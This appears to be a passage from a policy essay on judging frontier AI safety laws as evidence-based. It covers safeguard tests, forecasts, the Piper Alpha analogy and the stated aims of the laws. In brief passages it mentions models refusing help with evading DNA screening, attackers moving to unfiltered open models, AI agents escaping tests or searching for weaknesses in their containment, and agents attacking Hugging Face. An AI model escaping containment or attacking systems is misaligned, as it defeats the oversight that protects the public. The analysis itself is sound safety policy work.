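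Outsiders have run similar comparisons. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of one OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards. SecureBio asked each version for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Filters off, model's own training only (first version) | 2% |
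| Filters off, model's own training only (after OpenAI's update) | 100% |
| All the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public product | 100% |

OpenAI made the update after SecureBio told it about the 2% figure. The update made a very large difference with the filters off but none with them on, because the model already refused every request. So the measured effect of a safeguard depends on which other safeguards are running, and a legislator can't find the effect of a whole standard by adding up the effects of its parts. The update is still worth having, because attackers may get past the filters and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

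### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Each of these tests shows what a safeguard did in one setting. Cartwright gives two conditions under which an intervention would have the same effect elsewhere. It must play the same causal role there, and the helping factors it needs must be present to the same extent, on average, as in the trial. If either condition fails, she thinks a matching result would be pure luck.

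The trial of an antibiotic for HIV-infected children in Zambia shows how people try to meet these conditions. An earlier trial in Côte d'Ivoire had tested the drug on adults, but United Nations agencies hoped to treat children, many of whom lived where bacteria often resisted it. The Zambian trial tested children in a country with high resistance, so it was a much better guide. Cartwright asks what other differences might have mattered. Her only fully general answer is that the two populations must share the same causal structure and the same distribution of every relevant factor, and she admits that nobody can use this as a practical check. A policymaker has to know how the intervention works to judge which differences matter.

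When a filter blocks a request in a test, the tester goes without the answer, but outside the test, someone whose request is blocked may get the answer from another model. The nutrition programme in Bangladesh failed in a similar way, when families gave a child the extra food in place of the usual meal.

The helping factors are easy to overlook because they are present in every test. For instance, the filter was switched on, and the model ran on the developer's computers, where the tester could not remove the filter, whereas someone who downloads an open model can run it without one.

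Cartwright also warns that carrying out a policy can change the conditions it depended on. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), investigates a possible case. Some developers keep specialised biological AI tools private to prevent misuse, which works only if outsiders can't build their own. AISI and SecureBio designed a test of whether AI agents could recreate such tools from limited published information. SecureBio ran the test on the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, which scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks and sometimes beat the published tool. The same rule restricting access to these tools might have worked well in 2024 but achieve much less now.

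### How a 90% block can become a 2% reduction

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to get a model's help with a biological attack, and a safeguard blocks 90% of such attempts in a test. A new standard requires developers to use the safeguard. The numbers in this example are invented, except for one estimate near the end, which comes from the Active Site trial.

| Step | Assumption | Attempts stopped |
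|---|---|---|
| Test result | The safeguard blocks 90% of attempts | 900 |
| Coverage | Only 70% of attempts involve models that the standard covers | 630 |
| Compliance | The safeguard is on and working for 80% of those | 504 |
| Moving elsewhere | Half of the people it blocks get the same help from an unprotected model | 252 |
| Adaptation | Attackers learn, and the block rate falls from 90% to 75% | 210 |

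The share of attempts that the safeguard stops is now

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.21.

No single step is disastrous, and the safeguard still stops 75% of the attempts that reach it, but it stops only 21% of all attempts.

The steps also affect one another. If the standard covered every capable model and every developer complied, people who were blocked would have no unprotected model to switch to, and the same safeguard would stop 750 attempts. Improving the filter to block 95% of attempts, without closing those gaps, would raise the number stopped only from 210 to 266. On these numbers, a legislator should worry much more about open models and developers who ignore the rules than about the quality of the filter.

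The 21% still isn't the effect of the standard, because some developers would have used the safeguard anyway. Suppose those developers receive 400 of the 560 attempts that reach a protected model. Their filters would stop 400 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 150 attempts without the standard, so the standard stops only 60 more, or 6% of the total. The 6% slightly understates the standard's effect, because without the standard users would have more unprotected models to move to.

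Most people who get a model's help would fail regardless, and some would succeed without it. Suppose that 1% succeed without help and 1.42% succeed with it, the Active Site trial's pooled estimate. Without the standard, 850 people get help and 150 don't, so about 13.6 succeed. With it, 790 get help and 210 don't, so about 13.3 succeed. The standard reduces successful attacks by just under 2%. If help from newer models made success five times as likely, the number would fall from 44 to 41.6, a reduction of about 5.5%.

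A real calculation could come out much higher. The people who test safeguards are often skilled at jailbreaking, so a filter may stop a larger share of ordinary attackers than the test suggests. Filters may also discourage people from trying, and they can alert a developer to someone who should be reported to the police. A blocking rate doesn't include these benefits, so any estimate of a standard's effect has to account for them as well as for the losses.

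### Does a small effect still count?

Gade's test sets no minimum effect size, so a 2% reduction passes if the argument for it is sound. A reduction that small may not be worth the cost of the standard.

A step where the effect might vanish is a bigger problem. In the example, if every developer would have used the safeguard anyway, the standard would stop nothing, however well the safeguard did in tests. The effect could even reverse. When someone gives up on a monitored model and downloads an open one, no developer can see what they ask. If developers would have caught many of these people, moving them elsewhere could do more harm than the filter prevents. A legislator who relies on a safeguard test needs some reason to think the effect won't vanish or reverse, even if she can't put a number on every step.

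She also needs a standard that requires the safeguard. Existing American laws mostly don't, so Anthropic's results support SB 53 only to the extent that the law causes developers to use or keep filters they otherwise wouldn't. Anthropic had built the first version of its filters before the law applied to anyone. The results would support a law much more strongly if it specifically required filters against biological misuse.

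SecureBio's report contains evidence for a different requirement, the independent testing before release that California's November recommendations would make compulsory. With its filters off, OpenAI's model refused 2% of dangerous requests. After an outside tester reported this, the updated model refused all of them. OpenAI might have found the problem itself, and it had invited the test, which a developer with something to hide might not do. But these results compare a model before and after outside testing, which bears directly on what a testing requirement is supposed to achieve.

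## Can forecasts or the experience of other industries supply the comparison?

A legislator who has only a trial of one safeguard must still work out the effect of the whole standard. Forecasters can estimate directly how likely a catastrophe would be with and without a set of rules. If regulators in another industry imposed a similar rule decades ago, people can look up what followed. Forecasts and analogies can both supply a comparison of whole standards, but the best examples so far support much weaker claims than readers might expect from their headline figures.

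### A forecast with safeguards and without them

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biosecurity experts and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments for its July 2025 study. The median expert put the risk of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, compared with a baseline of 0.3%. With a package of safeguards also in place, the estimate was 0.4%.

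If the package is policy A and the same world without it is the comparator B, the implied effect is

0.4% − 1.25% = −0.85 percentage points.

AI had added 0.95 points to the baseline risk, so the package would remove about 89% of the added risk (0.85/0.95). It would remove 68% of the total risk, which includes the baseline risk that exists without AI.

These figures apply only to that package. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the study, lists what the experts had to imagine: developers would guard their models against jailbreaks and keep the weights closed, and major economies would require screening of DNA and RNA orders. No American state law on frontier AI bans open weights, and no state can make suppliers in other countries screen their orders. The 0.4% is consistent with screening producing nearly all of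 the package's effect or very little of it. A legislator who cited the 89% in support of a rule on jailbreaks alone would be attributing the effect of the whole package to one part of it.

The 0.85 points are also a difference between two medians, which may differ from the reduction a typical expert expects. An example with three invented experts shows how large the gap can be.

| Expert | Risk without the package | Risk with the package | Reduction in points |
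|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Ben | 1.25% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| Carla | 5% | 0.4% | 4.6 |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 |

The medians in the middle columns are the same as in the real survey, but the median reduction these three experts expect is only 0.1 points. The real experts may have agreed much more closely than these three. A policymaker would need each person's pair of answers to find out.

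The effect also depends on the scenario. If there were a 10% chance that AI would let half of all non-experts make influenza by 2028, that scenario would contribute 0.085 points to the package's expected benefit. Any benefit in milder scenarios would add to that. The institute also asked about a scenario in which AI enabled 10% of non-experts to make the virus, and the package again brought the risk back close to the baseline.

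### How accurate have such forecasts been?

Nobody can check the 1.25% and 0.4% forecasts directly, because telling such risks apart would take centuries of observation. The case for trusting them has to rest on how accurate similar forecasters have been on questions whose outcomes are now known.

The Active Site trial, which tested whether language models helped novices with laboratory work, provides one such check. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of participants would complete all three core tasks.

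| | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Median of everyone | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The virologists did worst at predicting how many people would succeed. The institute suggests that forecasting skill may help more here than subject knowledge, though it warns that the groups were small and the result noisy. But a policymaker mainly needs the difference between the table's two columns, and on that the virologists were hardly worse than the superforecasters. Both groups expected the models to help, and the main result showed no sign of it. However, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, which the superforecasters' medians implied, so the result counts against them less than the table suggests.

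On another question, most experts in the July study erred in the opposite direction. They thought that no model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months of their answers. Models had probably also reached another of the study's thresholds, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. So the experts underestimated how fast models would improve on tests, while the forecasters in the later survey overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. Together, these errors suggest that the link between test scores and real danger is weaker than many people assumed, and an estimate of what safeguards would achieve depends on that link.

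The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. A model had done so by the time of the second survey, yet the median forecast of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, made before respondents saw the trial's results, was again 0.3%. The second survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, which should have raised the estimates if anything. Some respondents may not have heard about o3, and the two panels were different, although the generalists in the first survey had given much the same answers as the experts. The most likely explanation is that people's estimates of the risk if something happened can differ greatly from their estimates once it has happened. If so, the 0.4% estimate is as suspect as the 1.5% estimate.

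Of the 65 forecasters who estimated the overall risk again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, although the institute writes in its summary that most lowered theirs. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first round, the middle half of the answers had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, so a policymaker could get very different estimates depending on which forecasters they asked.

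Forecasts of social science experiments have a longer record. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, of which 66 had results. People overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the real effect quite well. Experts in the field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. A policymaker therefore has good reason to average many forecasts rather than rely on the most confident forecasters, and to expect safeguards to achieve less than forecasters say.

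### Forecasts by AI models

AI models now forecast the results of experiments well, and far more cheaply than a panel of experts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of recent experiments and asked them to predict the results. She used only papers that appeared after each model's training data ended, and the models could not search the web. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how widely an outcome varies), or about 0.8 points on a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Its average squared error was 39% lower than that from guessing the mean effect in the other papers.

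Astra and the other models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models tested, between 75% and 83% of the results fell inside these ranges, and wider ranges tended to go with larger errors. A policymaker could therefore learn something about a forecast's likely error from the width of its range.

Errors that are small for test scores can be enormous for catastrophes. For an event that either happens or doesn't, with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.11 when p is 1.25%. The biosecurity experts' reduction of 0.85 points is then

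0.0085 / 0.11 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations,

a little less than Astra's average error of 0.098. The comparison is rough, since a model would probably make smaller errors about an event this rare. But it shows why a good record on ordinary experiments doesn't establish that anyone can forecast the effect of a frontier AI standard.

The experiments also differ from a standard in other ways. Of the 39 papers Vivalt started with, 37 reported randomised studies. The other two studied policies, namely school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. She also chose experiments with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. For now, policymakers could most sensibly use AI forecasts to decide which trials of single safeguards are worth running.

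### Why a forecast "if the law passes" is not the law's effect

Even a perfectly accurate forecast can mislead a legislator who wants to know what passing a law would do. If she asks how likely a catastrophe is "if the law passes", the answer will reflect both the law's effects and the circumstances that led to its passage.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight uses vitamin D to criticize proposals to make decisions by betting on what will happen under each option. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. Someone betting on whether a stranger will die should therefore consider the stranger's vitamin D level, even if the vitamin does nothing, because people with high levels also tend to be thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. The bettor needs P(death | vitamin D), the chance of death given a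 person's level, but someone deciding whether to take a supplement needs P(death | do(vitamin D)), the chance of death if she raises her own level and nothing else about her changes.

AI laws are likely to have this problem severely, because legislators tend to act when they are frightened. Suppose next year's models have an even chance of being very dangerous, and a proposed law would halve the risk of catastrophe whether or not they are.

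| | Dangerous models | Mild models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 2% | 0.2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 1% | 0.1% |

If a forecaster learns only that the law has passed, she should conclude that there is an 80% chance that the models are dangerous. Her forecast is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.82%.

If she learns that the law has failed, the models are probably mild, and her forecast is

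0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.56%.

Both forecasts are correct, but together they make the law look harmful. To find the law's effect, she has to keep the chance of dangerous models at 50% in both cases, which gives a risk of 0.55% with the law and 1.1% without it. The same error can also make a law look more effective than it is. A government that passes a strict law may be careful about AI in general, and forecasters would credit the law with the results of everything else that government does.

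The biosecurity survey avoided part of this problem by having experts assume the same AI capability with and without the safeguards. But the experts may still have reasoned that if all the major economies screen DNA orders, their governments also cooperate on other dangers. It would be better to tell forecasters that a coin toss decides whether the rule takes effect, because the rule's adoption would then not be evidence about anything else in the world.

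Robin Hanson, the economist best known for advocating such markets, acknowledged in 2013 that prices could mislead when decision-makers know things that traders do not. He still disagrees with Dynomight about what follows, because he thinks traders will settle on whichever conditional estimate wins them the most money, and that decision-makers should use that one. In the example, he would be right if forecasters already knew how dangerous the models were, since they would then learn nothing new from Congress's vote. But legislators get classified briefings and companies' private test results, so forecasters will often learn something from how they vote.

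It is also hard to reward forecasters for correctly predicting what each policy would do, because once a government has chosen one, nobody can score the forecasts about the others. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the known remedy, which is to choose partly at random so that any option might be tested. The government must then sometimes adopt a policy that forecasters think is worse. A company testing web pages can accept that, but it is hard to imagine a legislature choosing a safety law this way.

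*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that forecasters ask how outcomes would change under different strategies, and that officials use the answers to prepare for a range of futures rather than plan around a single number. This advice is sensible if forecasters also specify in each question what else stays the same.

### Asking experts which measures work

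An easier approach is to ask experts whether they think a measure would be effective. Before any of the American state laws existed, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). Depending on the type of risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would effectively reduce it. Between 62% and 87% said the same of independent audits before release. Over 90% thought each measure was technically feasible.

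These percentages show how many experts agreed, but they are a poor guide to how much a measure would achieve. Incident reports could rank above audits if every expert thought reports would reduce a risk by 2% and half thought audits would reduce it by 60%. The experts also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. Incident reporting ranked near the top of the survey, but when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, California's reporting rule did not cover the attack. The experts may have been right about incident reporting, but they had in mind a better rule than California's.

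In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate for business as usual and another for a world in which governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the average estimate fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, from 21.5% to about 12% for AI with dangerous capabilities, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers.

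These comparisons are more recent and cover more dangers than the biosecurity survey, but the experts had to decide for themselves what "pragmatic" efforts would be. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short on purpose and admit that experts may have imagined different policies, such as SB 53 or an international treaty. A legislator could cite the survey as evidence that doing something sensible beats doing nothing, but not as evidence that a particular bill would make the nine-point difference. Saeri and colleagues also say that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The threshold of $100 billion in losses helps to explain why the figures are so much higher than the biosecurity experts' estimates.

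### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

An analogy starts from observed outcomes. People discussing industrial safety often cite Britain's offshore oil industry, where a disaster led to a new kind of regulation and researchers later measured the results.

On July 6, 1988, gas condensate leaked from a pump on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea after maintenance work. The explosions and fire killed 167 people. The industry had until then followed detailed prescriptive rules, which encouraged companies to tick off requirements instead of studying the dangers of their own platforms. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. New regulations, which took effect in May 1993, required the operator of each installation to write a safety case, a document that identifies the major hazards and shows that the risks have been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. After November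 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

The resemblance to frontier AI rules is easy to see, since developers also write their own accounts of the dangers and how they will control them. The outcome measure is promising too. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, used leaks of oil and gas, which are far more common than disasters and can start them, as one did on Piper Alpha. They found a statistically significant fall in leaks between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the type, age and location of installations, the depth of the water and other factors. Energy Voice, an industry news site, reported an average fall of 3.2% a year. Over 16 years that compounds to

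1 − 0.968¹⁶ ≈ 0.41,

or 41% fewer leaks.

The study can't support Energy Voice's claim that the safety case regime caused the whole fall. Its data begin about two years after the regulations took effect and cover only installations subject to them, so they lack both the earlier period and the comparison group that a difference-in-differences study needs. Leaks might have fallen just as fast under the old rules because technology was improving. Or the regulations might have caused a large drop in 1993, before the data begin, in which case 41% would be too low. The fall was also uneven. *Deepwater aftermath*, a consultancy's comparison of the two disasters, notes that serious leaks reached a record low in 2008/09 and then rose the next year to the level of five years before.

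HSE tried to separate the effect of the regulations from other influences while people still remembered the disaster. For *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. Some managers thought the shock of the disaster had been the biggest influence, and one called the regulations a "happy coincidence" because his company had been changing its systems anyway. Managers generally expected better safety management to reduce accidents in the long run, but could not separate its effect from other causes.

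HSE also reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, based on risk calculations in a limited number of safety cases. Operators had written these safety cases to get permission to operate. The calculations are predictions about accidents, made by companies with an interest in the result, though they may have been honest and careful.

The offshore record therefore shows that safety can improve over a long period under a regime of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence that the regime caused the improvement. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, there were nonetheless calls for the United States to replace its prescriptive rules with something closer to Britain's, as Paterson recounts in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*. A disaster on that scale is a good reason to look for a better system, but it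 provides almost no evidence of how much safer a particular alternative would be.

### What would have to be alike

Even if the safety case regime caused the improvement offshore, a frontier AI standard would have a similar effect only if it worked in the same way and the conditions that helped offshore were also present.

HSE could shut down a platform by refusing to accept its safety case. Under California's SB 53, no official has to approve a developer's safety framework before the developer releases a model. If oil companies thought hard about their hazards because of that threat of refusal, the British experience supports a licensing law much better than it supports SB 53.

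Oil platforms also change more slowly than frontier models. Operators originally had to resubmit their safety cases every three years, and a platform's pipes and pumps would mostly stay the same in that time. A safety case for a frontier model could be out of date within months. An oil company also has strong reasons of its own to prevent gas leaks, because a leak may kill its workers and destroy its platform. Much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people outside the company, so a developer might put less effort into an assessment that nobody checks.

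Offshore gas safety is a poor analogy for rules against AI misuse, because people trying to misuse a model study its defences and look for a way round them. It is a better analogy for rules about models escaping from tests, because many of these escapes resemble industrial accidents. Regulators could count them much as HSE counts leaks. The analogy is still imperfect, because an AI agent can search for weaknesses in its containment.

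Drilling companies made a similar complaint about the offshore rules, which the government had written in response to the explosion on Piper Alpha, a large production platform. Managers of drilling rigs told the Aberdeen researchers that the rules had little relevance to their work. Legislators should not assume that a lesson from Piper Alpha applies to data centres when managers doubted that it applied to other installations in the same sea.

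### Comparing the forecast with what happened

The offshore regulations also allow a small test of whether officials can predict what a rule will do. Before the regulations took effect, HSE's economists forecast that compliance would cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £2 billion. The later evaluation put the cost up to the end of 1995 at between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion, at the low end of the forecast.

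This is one success, and the forecast was fairly easy to meet because its upper limit was two-thirds higher than its lower one. The agency was also evaluating its own work, although it had hired outside researchers to collect the figures. The companies had to separate spending due to the regulations from spending they would have undertaken after the disaster anyway, so the later figure depends partly on an estimate of what would have happened without the rules.

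HSE had no comparably firm figure for the accidents the regulations had prevented. Companies record what they spend on safety, but nobody can record an explosion that didn't happen. The same will be true of frontier AI. A legislator choosing between two bills could ask developers what each would cost, check the answers against what companies already pay for audits and testing, and find out within a few years whether her cost estimates were right. If she cares about cost, she may have much firmer grounds for calling the cheaper bill evidence-based than she could ever have for saying the same of the other bill's ability to prevent catastrophes.

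## Whose preferences must a standard serve, and where are they stated?

Gade's second condition requires the evidence to support the policy according to a preference that the policymaker actually holds. For example, a legislator with good figures on cost can call the cheaper of two bills evidence-based only if she wants low cost. Checking this condition requires knowing what the policymaker wants, and for frontier AI standards the public record contains several different preferences, sometimes within a single law.

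### Why stated aims have to stand in for held ones

Outsiders can learn what a policymaker wants only from what she says and does, and both can mislead them. A legislator who votes for a mild safety law to keep a stricter one off the agenda is unlikely to say so in public. Actions are harder to fake than statements, but they depend on a policymaker's beliefs as well as her aims. An official who shortens a safety review may care little about safety, or he may think the reviewers can finish sooner.

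An aim stated in a law or an official report is public and dated, so a legislature that stated one aim in 2025 can't quietly switch to another in 2027 because the results look better against the new one. For most purposes, the public has to treat the stated aim as the legislature's actual aim, so any claim that rests on it is provisional.

### What the laws and their authors say they want

California's SB 53 states its two main aims in its findings, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. One finding mentions advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk, "which this act aims to address". The next gives the legislature's intent as "to create more transparency", and adds that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. A California Assembly committee analysis treats the second aim as a way to achieve the first, describing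 the bill as focusing on "transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability".

The law's definition of catastrophic risk makes the safety aim more precise. A catastrophe must come from a single incident and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A thousand separate thefts of $10 million each would cost $10 billion, but none would qualify. An incident with 51 serious injuries counts the same as one with 50,000 deaths. A policymaker who wants as few deaths as possible should therefore not judge a standard by the number of such catastrophes, because a standard that prevented four small ones but made an enormous one more likely could still look like a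 success.

Legislators can also copy their stated aims from another law. The findings of New York's RAISE Act include a sentence about a "robust and transparent evidence environment" that also appears in SB 53, which California had enacted three months earlier. New York's legislators may well have shared the aim, but a copied sentence is weak evidence that they had thought about it.

Company frameworks raise a similar doubt, because the law dictates their purpose. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large developer has to publish a document with that purpose, so outsiders can learn little from it about the company's preferences. They may learn more from changes to a framework, since the law requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. In February 2026, Anthropic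 dropped its commitment to pause, citing collective action problems. That reason could honestly come from a company that still wanted fewer catastrophes but thought that pausing while others continued would not prevent them, or from one that mainly feared losing customers.

The European Union's AI Act has a longer list of aims. The European Commission's *Article 1* gives its purpose as improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and "supporting innovation". It does not assign weights to these aims. With so many, almost any favourable finding would support the Act on one of them. If researchers found that the Act had made AI easier to sell across borders but nobody any safer, the EU could still call it evidence-based on the internal market.

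Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, proposed one in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which presents safety largely as a means to prosperity. The committee argues that Britain must spread AI through its economy to benefit from it, and that "this will not happen if AI is not trusted". It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

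The £400 billion is a possible effect of AI, though, and to credit a safety rule with part of it, the committee would need evidence that the rule increases trust and that trust increases adoption. Surveys could test both links within a few years. Five weeks earlier the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had stressed danger instead, saying that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control", according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). An MP can want both safety and growth, but a rule that reassured the public without restraining any company would serve only growth.

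### Those who put innovation first

President Trump's recent orders on AI have a different aim. One from January 2025 made it national policy to sustain America's "global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). In December the White House (2025) criticized state laws that "threaten to stymie innovation" and called for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones".

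In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order on government testing of advanced models, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). On June 2 he signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It attributes America's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and invites developers to submit their most advanced models for review before release. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the government's review window had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

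The cut suggests how the administration weighed competitiveness against scrutiny, though officials may also have decided that 30 days was enough. The order's title includes the word "security", which the policy statement uses to mean hardening American computer systems and protecting American inventions from theft (Federal Register, 2026). A reader who took it to mean protecting the public from AI models would judge the order against the wrong aim.

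People who put competitiveness first also have to meet Gade's first condition. To call the shorter window evidence-based, the administration would need evidence about America's lead under each version. The longer window could add up to 60 days before a model's release, if the developer chose to take part and the review used all the time allowed. The effect on the lead over China could be much smaller, because a developer can keep training its next model and using the current one internally while officials test it. In his remarks, Trump stated a preference clearly but did not compare America's lead under the two versions.

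Stated aims can also change quickly. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw the June order as a sharp break from the government's earlier position. Anyone evaluating federal policy over those months would have to say which stated aims they were judging it against.

### How the choice of aim decides what evidence is possible

The same standard can be almost impossible to test against one aim and fairly easy to test against another.

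| Aim | What researchers could compare | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer catastrophes | Catastrophes with and without the standard | Not for centuries |
| Fewer serious incidents | Incident counts from a source the law does not affect | A few years |
| More trust in AI | Surveys before and after | One or two years |
| More information about risk | What developers disclose before and after | About a year |
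| Low cost | Spending on audits, tests and reports | About a year |

A legislator who wants fewer catastrophes can still use inferred comparisons, such as a forecast or a trial of one safeguard, but she can't expect a direct measurement in her lifetime. Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as aimed at "generating more evidence about AI risks to inform future policies", which is a much more testable goal.

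Researchers could test this fairly easily. SB 53 requires large developers to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. Researchers could score every release from the year before the law and the year after it on these four items, since old web pages and model documents survive in archives. They could also score four topics that the law doesn't mention, such as energy use. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the average score rose from 1.8 to 3.1 on the required items and from 1.0 to 1.5 on the others. By the difference-in-differences method, the estimated effect of the law is

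(3.1 − 1.8) − (1.5 − 1.0) = 0.8 items per release.

This comparison works even if the law covers every important developer, because each company supplies both sets of scores. It assumes that disclosure on the two sets of topics would have risen equally without the law. It would understate the law's effect if writing the required reports made companies more open about everything.

### Is information a fair aim or an easy one?

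If SB 53 is judged as a way of producing information, it could pass Gade's test within a year or so of taking effect. But the evidence that it prevents catastrophes may never be more than inference. Judging it by the information it produces could look like changing the goal to one the law can meet.

But California's legislature stated this aim in the law, before anyone had results. Gade recommends stating the aim first, which is very different from searching the results for something that went well. He also excludes no preference, and people have good reasons to want this one. The findings of SB 53 connect transparency with accountability, competition and public trust, which citizens might value even if no catastrophe threatened them. Policymakers also routinely judge policies by intermediate results. They judge a reading programme by reading scores, for example, though its supporters mostly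 hope it will lead to better lives.

The strongest objection is that a law requiring disclosure will produce disclosure almost by definition, provided companies obey it. If that is enough, any law can pass by adopting its own requirements as its aim. A law requiring AI engineers to wear yellow hats would be evidence-based if its aim were to have them wear yellow hats. Gade's test excludes evidence that officials carried out a reform as planned, and counting published reports is close to relying on that kind of evidence. The Assembly's analysis makes the problem worse because it treats transparency as a means. If disclosure turned out to do nothing for safety, many of the law's supporters would probably lose interest in it.

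The objection is right about counting documents, but publishing documents is not the same as informing people. SB 53's findings call for reporting that is "consistent and sufficient" and for information that is timely and accurate, and a law can fail to deliver that even if every company complies. A company could publish 200 pages and leave out the one result that matters. A better measure would be whether outsiders can answer questions they could not answer before, such as whether a model crossed a danger threshold in testing. The aim is demanding enough that SB 53 has already fallen short of it, since its reporting duty did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

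Under Gade's conditions, then, a policymaker can use the information aim, but she has to name it. She could soon be justified in claiming that SB 53 is evidence-based as a way of informing officials about AI risk. But if she called it "an evidence-based safety law", most people would assume that someone had evidence of fewer accidents. The information the law produces will not automatically supply that evidence, because much of it will be evidence of hazards.

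### A legislature has no single preference

Gade's policymaker can be an organisation, which raises the question of what it means for an organisation to want something. SB 53 became law after long negotiations. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it. Governor Newsom, who signed it, said that it "does a little, not enough" (quoted by ARI). The Future of Privacy Forum reports that he also presented the law as a blueprint for other states, so he had aims beyond those in the law's findings.

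Suppose 45 members of an 80-seat chamber vote for a bill. Twenty want fewer catastrophes, 15 want more information, and ten want to head off something stricter. None of these aims has a majority, even among the bill's supporters. If we counted only preferences shared by most members, we would have to conclude that the chamber had none, even though most members voted for the bill.

A more workable approach is to treat the enacted aims as the legislature's own. Courts and citizens hold a company to its contracts without asking why each director voted for them, and they can hold a legislature to its findings in the same way. An individual member who calls the law evidence-based would still have to rely on her own aim. But drafters can easily add aims, and the longer the list, the easier it is to find one that the evidence supports.

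Choosing between aims is harder still for a group. Suppose three equal blocs must choose between a strict law, a disclosure law and no law.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Strict law | Disclosure law | No law |
| Bloc 2 | Disclosure law | No law | Strict law |
| Bloc 3 | No law | Strict law | Disclosure law |

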